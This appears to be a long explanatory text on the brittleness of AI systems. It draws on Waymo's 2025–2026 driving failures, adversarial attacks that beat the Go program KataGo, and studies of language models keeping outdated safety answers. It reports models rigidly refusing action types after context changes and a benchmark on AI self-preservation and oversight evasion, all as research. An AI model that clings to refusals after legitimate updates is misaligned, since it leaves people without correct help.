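Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, offered driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas by November 2026 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But during 2025 and 2026, they drove past stopped school buses, blocked streets during a power cut, entered floodwater and drove into closed roadworks. In most of these cases, the cars had detected what was in front of them but responded wrongly.

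### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. The car had come out of a side street, passed close to children getting off, and turned left across the front of the bus, according to questions NHTSA later sent Waymo. By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 such incidents since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them a student was still in the road.

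Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the software to keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes identified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as holding the bus up, and drove the car on to clear the way.

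The fault was therefore one of judgment. Two sensible aims conflicted, as they did for Speedy on Mercury, and the less important one took precedence. The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before, so it would have passed a test that used the old predictions.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars so that staying put for a school bus took precedence over keeping out of its way. The Austin district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, which would have cut about eight hours of service a day. Waymo refused because it believed the new software was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models*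 (2025), that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect.

Austin's count had reached 23 by late January, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents with Atlanta's buses since May 2025. If the first happened in May, the August release can't have caused it.

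One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's error. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

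On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said every affected car had the fix. NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The fix may have made incidents less frequent even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six months of school, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because, as the blog Bot Mutiny (2026) notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, the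 public version of the filing hides the total.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That suggests some improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the offence and the police to act on it. For example, the earliest case in Waymo's recall filing did not lead to a citation.

### A power cut in San Francisco

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled in the streets and added to the gridlock. According to SFist, a local news site, Waymo said the cars had all sent requests to its control centre at once to confirm how to proceed at junctions without working signals, which overwhelmed the staff.

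Waymo said after the outage that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California law requires of drivers, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. By that account, the cars perceived the situation and usually judged it correctly. The failure was in acting, because some stayed stopped while waiting for a confirmation that came late.

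A small remote staff is enough as long as cars need help independently of one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 800 cars needs one minute of an assistant's time every 200 minutes. On average, four cars need help at any moment. If the requests are independent, the number of cars needing help at once follows a Poisson distribution and exceeds 12 only about 0.03% of the time. A company with 12 assistants could search months of records and rarely find a queue.

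Then the power fails in half the city, and 400 of the cars each reach a dark signal and have to ask for help after every four minutes of driving. The 12 assistants can release a total of 12 cars a minute, so only 48 of the 400 are moving at any time. The other 352 are stopped in the street, each for about 29 minutes. To prevent this, the company would need at least 80 assistants on duty, most of whom would have nothing to do on any other day.

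A bigger fleet makes the problem worse. When requests are independent, the reserve a company needs for random peaks grows only with the square root of average demand. A fleet of 3,200 cars would keep 16 assistants busy on average and need about 16 more in reserve, so a team of 32 could do the work of four separate teams of 12. In the power cut, however, requests grow in proportion to the fleet, and the company would need 320 assistants.

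Stopping to wait for help is also a safe default only if few cars do it at once. Hundreds of cars stopped during an emergency can block fire engines and ambulances. San Francisco had already complained about Cruise's cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles.

Waymo again announced a new capability as the remedy. It would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This reduces the number of requests for help, which is more practical than hiring enough staff for the worst day, but power cuts are only one of the events that can make many cars request help at the same time. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also mentions traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks, without giving the cause.

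### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet at the time.

The perception system had worked, but the software chose the wrong response. Slowing down is a good response to most doubts on the road, because it gives the driver time to see more and makes any impact less severe. It is also a natural compromise when a program can't determine whether to stop or continue. But slowing down doesn't make it safe to enter deep water.

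SFist thinks the behaviour was probably an overcorrection, since earlier Waymos had stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. It bases this on a single video, so it is guessing at the engineers' reasons. But the engineers did have to balance stopping too often against stopping too rarely, just as Uber's engineers had to weigh needless braking against late braking.

This time, Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where its cars could drive. On the day of the accident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA (2026) marked the remedy as "not supplied" in its acknowledgement.

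A restriction of this kind takes hours to introduce, whereas the school-bus software took weeks. But someone has to know in advance where the water will rise, which is difficult with flash floods. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April restrictions had apparently not been strict enough.

### Closed lanes on freeways

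Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, noted that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds. He also said that roadworks and police activity, both of which soon caused trouble, can be different on freeways.

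| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo limited freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and changed the software |
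| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame | California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |
| 6 November | One car in San Francisco tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | The same ban covered this incident |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the April and May events and gives two causes. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which is a fault of perception. In the Bay Area they failed to recognise the roadworks, or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Giving too much weight to other hazards is a fault of judgment. It could arise because a closed lane is usually empty, so a program that favours space around the car may rate it the best lane to use.

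Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that entered roadworks in May, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". Police chased the car until it left the freeway.

The April repair was largely operational and concerned planned closures. It did not stop the seven cars that drove between cones in May. Waymo's new software for the June recall was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car if it might be in a closed area. Waymo also made more remote help available to cars that entered a closed area. It started to return to freeways on 25 June, before it had updated every car.

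The November incidents showed that this was not enough. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways, and its Department of Motor Vehicles called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in every other state too.

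The police manoeuvre on Interstate 280 was a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says he was confused when he first encountered one while driving. He had no rule for traffic breaks, but he slowed down because he knew enough about what police do to see that the officer swerving in front of him didn't want him to speed up. McCarthy had complained that MYCIN lacked this sort of background knowledge, and the Waymo that tried to get past apparently didn't use it either.

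On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and lists 11 events between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Waymo had no permanent remedy yet, so it had gone back to the narrower operating area.

The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May, in which a Waymo had stopped at a junction because an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. A person would assume that the instruction still applied. The software acted on what its sensors detected at that moment, much as Uber's software had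 discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. Waymo completed a software remedy on 6 November.

### The crash record

Waymo's main answer to criticism is its crash rate. It counts crashes of a given severity over the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, divides by those miles, and compares the result with an estimate for human drivers in the cities where it operates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

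| Reported in | Waymo's claim |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries; 92% fewer with injured pedestrians |
| Spring 2026, over 170 million miles | 13 times safer in crashes that involve pedestrians |
| November 2026 | 95% fewer serious crashes; 82% fewer crashes with any injury |

The spring figure is from the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, and the latest figures are from Potter. "Thirteen times safer" means a reduction of about 92%, so the pedestrian claim hardly changed in those months.

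Waymo produced all of these figures, and the human crash rate is the most open to dispute. Some human crashes go unrecorded because drivers often settle small ones without calling the police. Researchers have to correct for these missing reports, and too large a correction overstates the human crash rate. The human miles also have to come from roads similar to those Waymo drives on. But modest errors would not eliminate the gap. If Waymo had put the human rate at twice its true value, the 82% reduction would shrink to 64% and the 95% reduction to 90%. The estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage in injury crashes to disappear.

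NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI back the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles still tripled in a year, because many more of the cars were on the road.

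In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, argues that driverless cars should meet a higher standard than outperforming human drivers, and wants developers to get the introduction right before the cars become widespread. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that NHTSA investigated earlier Waymo collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles, and said that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". None of the 16 collisions in the resulting recall injured anyone.

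The crash record also contains very little about the four failures. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault and reported none from the closed freeway lanes, the car in the creek was empty, and the cars in the power cut were standing still. The failures endangered or obstructed people without causing the injuries that the statistics count. The statistics do include a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough given that it was near a school at drop-off time.

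### Safer on average, worse in unusual places

Even if every failure did lead to injuries, a fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall but much more dangerous in particular situations. Suppose, again with invented rates, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary roads and 40 per million in unusual conditions such as floods or closed lanes. A driverless fleet has 0.7 per million on ordinary roads but 2,000 per million in unusual conditions, 50 times the human rate. One mile in 10,000 is driven in unusual conditions. The table gives the number of injury crashes over 100 million miles.

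| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miles | 400 | 70 |
| Unusual miles | 0.4 | 20 |
| Total | 400.4 | 90 |

Waymo's fleet has about 78% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In unusual conditions, it would have to be more than 800 times as dangerous as human drivers for the total number of injury crashes to be equal.

This can happen because people and software tend to fail for different reasons. Many human drivers crash on ordinary roads when they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Software has none of these weaknesses, and nearly all miles are driven on ordinary roads. But a sober, attentive person does better when the right action depends on knowing why the police have blocked a road or what floodwater does to a car.

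The school bus cases fit this pattern less well, since five human drivers also passed the bus that the Waymo passed in Austin. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the rate. Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

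Waymo's scale makes rare errors visible. The recall filing lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At about 2 million miles a week, the fleet received roughly one citation every 1.2 million miles, a distance that would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year a century to cover. For the fleet, that meant one about every four days. Because all the cars run nearly the same software, a single release introduced the fault everywhere, and Waymo could correct it everywhere within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

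That release is a reason for caution about Waymo's long record. Its cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but with software that did not yet contain the August error. Those miles were also mostly on city streets, because public freeway rides began only in November 2025. In the invented example, if expansion makes unusual miles ten times as common, the fleet's advantage over human drivers falls from 78% to 33%, even if the software and the drivers stay the same.

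## Whether more skill or wider training removes brittleness: Go programs and language models

Waymo's record suggests that a system can be much safer than people on average and still fail in unusual places. Developers may hope that these failures will also disappear once a system is skilled enough, or once it has learned from so much material that little is unfamiliar. The board game Go is a good test of the first hope, because the best programs have been far stronger than any person for years. Language models test the second, because they learn from text on almost every subject.

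### How a weak player beat the strongest Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point beside it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

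In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's reply. It started from random play against an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as it began to win.

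The first adversary won on something close to a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, using about 14% of the computing that went into training KataGo, and the adversary learned to win by capturing stones. It also beat the uncorrected version.

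| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence, since ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

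The adversary is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single ranking from weakest to strongest fits these results.

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, learned to do the same thing himself by studying the adversary's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, then the strongest available on KGS, an online Go server. He also won a game in which the program started with nine extra stones on the board, an advantage that would make a top professional almost certain to beat anyone.

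### Why KataGo misjudges rings

The adversary and Pelrine both lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group, then surround and capture the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a cause in a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning it passed information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu suspected that it had learned a simple way to add up the empty points beside a group. In a simplified version, each stone adds the empty points beside it to a running total and passes the total to the next stone. The total stops at the end of a straight chain, but on a ring it can go round again, so a group with three empty points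 beside it may seem to have six and look safe.

Wu thought such a rule would work in over 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

KataGo also generated most of its training games by playing against itself. An opponent with KataGo's habits rarely builds a ring and attacks it, so KataGo rarely lost a practice game because of the mistake. Pelrine could make rings appear in nearly every game he played. The total variation distance between the training games and his games is therefore close to 1, and the bound on expected loss guarantees almost nothing about KataGo's play against him, despite its excellent average in training.

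KataGo's skill protected ordinary users. After it appeared in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals used it for about three years without anyone exploiting these faults, as far as Wang and colleagues know. But a system can also meet a weakness by chance, when no one is looking for one, as the Soviet warning satellites did in 1983.

### Three attempts at a repair

Such a weakness ought to be easy to fix in Go, because the rules don't change, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people can explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

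KataGo's developers had already introduced one of these defences in December 2022, when they began starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. For another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

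| Defence | Games lost to earlier attacks | Games lost to a newly trained attack, with 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | None to the original adversary | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% to the original adversary, with 512 visits | 78% |

The new attacks in the table all used rings again, but with different sizes, positions and stones inside. These changes make little difference to a person defending against the attacks. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on without learning what they had in common.

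Training on rings also did not fix unrelated faults. Another adversary beat a version of KataGo from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but the move was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier position. The network's input marks moves that are illegal for this reason, so it contained the information needed to avoid the trap.

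The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little compute, so training on a large enough collection might eventually cover them all. In the nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

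The vision transformer result suggests that the convolutional network is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves the same way it does. This fits the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings were too rare in training. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while someone tries to exploit it.

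### Newer results from games

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. Shin's win was very different from Pelrine's. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says that he played a standard opening of more than 50 moves without error and later split a large group in the centre. The handicap was worth about 18 points, and he won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. KataGo therefore made up points in both games, so the match is not evidence that it collapsed.

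One limitation Shin did notice is that KataGo takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. Self-play may explain this too. A bluff seldom works against an opponent as strong as KataGo, so the program has had little chance to learn that it might work against a tired human.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies programs trained by self-play on much smaller games, including simple forms of poker. An adversary takes away some of the moves a trained program could otherwise make. In one family of poker games, an adversary that chose which moves to remove gained 2.2 times the advantage of one that removed moves at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times when it had 5,531. Further training did not help the programs recover. The result supports the suspicion about self-play only weakly, because losing the best moves would also hurt a perfect player.

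### Medical questions without the expected answer

Language models have much of the ordinary knowledge that the Cyc project tried to write down by hand. When asked about cholera, a current model will normally stress replacing fluids, which MYCIN could not do. Wide training has therefore removed some of the failures that made expert systems notorious. It is less clear whether a model will apply its knowledge when a familiar question changes slightly.

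Bedi and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. The patients' symptoms were unchanged. All six language models tested did worse on the 68 altered questions. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and by about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that recognises which answer usually goes with a set of symptoms would do well on the original questions but worse on the altered ones, because the usual answer is no longer listed.

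The test may exaggerate the problem. Rejecting every wrong option is harder than recognising a right one, and people also tend to find such questions harder. The test also differs from practice, where patients don't come with a list of options. But doctors must sometimes conclude that none of the usual diagnoses fits, and a model that picks the closest one could do harm. All six models are old by late 2026, and DeepSeek-R1's much smaller drop in accuracy suggests that newer methods might help.

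### When the safe action becomes the dangerous one

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested twelve models, including several from 2026. They asked each question twice, the second time with an update that changed the right answer. In one example, a program on a file server is writing a lot of data when a compression job is scheduled, so it makes sense to log the activity and wait. In the update, a monitor shows that the program has scrambled over 4,000 files in 90 seconds, so it is evidently malicious and waiting is now harmful.

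They used 351 questions from a safety benchmark called PacifAIst, which covers conflicts between an AI system's survival and human safety, competing claims on scarce resources, and the temptation to evade oversight. For comparison, they altered 200 questions from two tests of common sense in the same way. Their measure, the brittle safety rate, is

P(the model keeps its original answer after the update, given that this answer was right before it)

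If a model gets 90 of 100 original questions right and keeps the same answer to 27 of those 90 after the update, its rate is 30%. Switching to a different wrong answer doesn't count, so the rate measures only how often the model repeats its original answer.

| Model | Safety questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
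| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 32.4% | 15.1% |

All twelve models had a higher rate on the safety questions than on the common-sense questions, although there were too few common-sense questions for Qwen's difference of 0.8 points to mean much. A good score on the original questions did not reliably predict a low brittle safety rate. In the scarce-resources category, every model got at least 91% of the originals right, but their brittle safety rates ranged from 13.7% to 90%.

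When the models failed to adapt, their written answers usually still took the update into account. Choi and Kwon had another language model classify 121 of these answers. For ten of the eleven models in this part of the study, every answer took the update into account. The exception was the small Llama model, which did so in 59% of its failures and sometimes refused to respond. In 76% of all the failures, the model rejected a type of action regardless of the circumstances. Cruise's fallback similarly applied a usually sensible rule in the wrong situation.

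### How much the safety test can show

A model cannot check whether a typed update is true. People who want to misuse a model often invent an emergency that seems to justify breaking a rule, so some resistance is useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of the failures that Choi and Kwon examined, compared with 2 of 73 for nine other models combined. Choi and Kwon call this over-generalised suspicion, partly because Claude never showed it on the common-sense questions. But people have little reason to invent an update to a common-sense puzzle, so it could be reasonable for Claude to be more suspicious of updates to the safety questions. Choi and Kwon accept that a model with a low failure rate might be easier to manipulate, which their test did not measure.

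The two sets of questions also differ in format and moral stakes, which may explain part of the gap between 32.4% and 15.1%. The safety questions are dilemmas with four options, whereas the common-sense questions have three or five options and usually less at stake morally. Language models wrote the updates, but human reviewers who checked a sample judged that 94.3% of those updates changed the right answer as intended.

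A smaller test dealt with the problem of unverifiable claims. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 workplace scenarios, including the one about the file server, in which the new information came from sensors or monitoring software. They then tried several automatic checks meant to block dangerous actions. Three that examined only the proposed action caught none of the 24 mistakes, because "log and wait" looks harmless. A language model that also had the current readings caught all 24. This is the best result one could expect, because the model had everything it needed to reach the right answer. Real monitoring data would rarely be as clear.

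### Sixteen hours or three

Even when the situation doesn't change, a model can complete much longer tasks than it can complete reliably. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with task horizons. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May 2026, the horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%.

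METR fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple form, with t for the length of the task and h for the 50% horizon,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

If h is 16 hours and P is 80% at 3 hours, then k ≈ 0.83. The model would then succeed 95% of the time on tasks that take a person about 27 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks that take about 4 minutes. These figures are rough extrapolations, not METR's own. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would fall below one minute.

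A low success rate is not necessarily brittleness. If failures were independent and someone could recognise them, three attempts at a task with an 80% success rate would produce at least one good result 99.2% of the time. Programmers can often work this way because they can run the code to check that it does what they wanted. Repetition is much less useful when the failures have a common cause, as they did when KataGo repeatedly lost ring-shaped groups of stones, and it is no use when the first attempt is applied to a patient before anyone can try again.

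### The case that brittleness is fading

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests whose puzzles are meant to be new to whoever attempts them. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best model at release scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. It scored 99.9% with software that managed its memory in a way OpenAI had designed. These results are hard to reconcile with the old complaint that such systems can only repeat what they have already seen.

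AI systems also tend to stop making the mistakes that are well-known examples of brittleness. By the end of 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the adversary that had beaten it 97% of the time. A language model won't diagnose a rusty car with measles unless someone asks it to pretend. People who predicted that these systems would always make a particular mistake have often needed a new example within a year or two.

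Wide knowledge also makes some repairs much easier. Developers can't explain rings to KataGo in words, so they have to change its training. A language model will often follow a new one-sentence instruction at once. In Choi and Kwon's test, the models on average gave up an outdated answer about two thirds of the time after reading a short update, with no retraining.

But doing well on new puzzles is a different skill from noticing that a familiar case has changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version of ARC-AGI and still kept its outdated answer to 17% of the safety questions. An ARC puzzle is obviously unfamiliar, so a solver knows it has to work out the rules. The altered medical questions look like ordinary exam questions, and a ring in Go looks like an ordinary group of stones until the capture.

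It is also unclear why a model stops failing on an old example. The model may have improved in general, or its developers may have trained it on that example and others like it. Researchers could tell the difference with KataGo by training a new adversary after each repair, and every time the adversary found another way to win. Testers of language models need new questions for the same reason. Choi and Kwon have released theirs, so a later model's good score on them would be weaker evidence of general improvement than the same score in May 2026.

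## Setting limits, detecting unfamiliar input and handing over to people

Since further training has not made Go programs or language models reliable in every situation, engineers also try to contain the remaining failures. They restrict a system to conditions it can handle, add detectors for unfamiliar input, and have a person take over when the system can't continue. These measures depend on one another, because a limit helps only if something detects when the system has crossed it, and detection helps only if a safe response follows.

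### Writing and enforcing limits

An operational design domain has to be precise enough for people or machines to check. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers define it by describing the system and its surroundings, with bounds on conditions such as rain and wind speed. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups the conditions into scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). A small driverless shuttle's domain might be mapped roads with speed limits up to 50 kilometres an hour, in daylight, with less than 5 millimetres of rain an hour and no snow on the road.

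The shuttle can check the road against a map and the daylight against a clock. It needs a sensor or a forecast to check for rain. It may have to rely on its own cameras to detect snow, but the software that interprets their images may itself fail in snow. Forecasts have limits too, as Waymo found with floods.

Narrow limits also make a system less useful. Engineers can exclude any part of the domain where tests reveal that the training data are thin, but Hodge and colleagues point out that a system confined in this way can't extend to new scenarios.

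### Hazards without a fault

The Uber and Cruise cars did harm even though investigators found no broken sensor in either. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It includes designs that cannot cope with a situation and misuse the makers could have foreseen. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faulty electronics and software.

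ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car ahead stops at a red light | Low sun hides a traffic signal from the camera |
| Unknown | A new kind of road sign that the car can safely ignore | A reflective lorry that the software mistakes for open road |

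Developers deal with known hazards by improving the design or by narrowing the domain, for instance by keeping the car off west-facing streets at sunset. They look for unknown hazards using simulations, track tests and road driving, and then treat any they find as known hazards. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is difficult because it may include hazards they haven't found.

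Knowing about a hazard is not enough either, as Uber's handling of jaywalkers showed.

### Why testing cannot exhaust the unknown

As with the gel in *Starfish*, a system with a constant probability p of failing on each independent trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

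After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but not that it is below one in 10,000.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

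The requirement grows if anyone dies during the test. The last two rows below come from applying their formula for tests with failures.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 12.5 |
| 1 | 435 million | 20 |
| 2 | 578 million | 26 |

Even cars with half the human death rate would probably fail the test, because they would have only about a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

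*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a different method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula for a record with no deaths. It also matters little for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, because the bell curve is a good approximation for 96 deaths.

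Assuming a constant failure rate is a bigger problem. The bound applies only to the software and mix of roads tested, and developers change both, as Waymo did in 2025.

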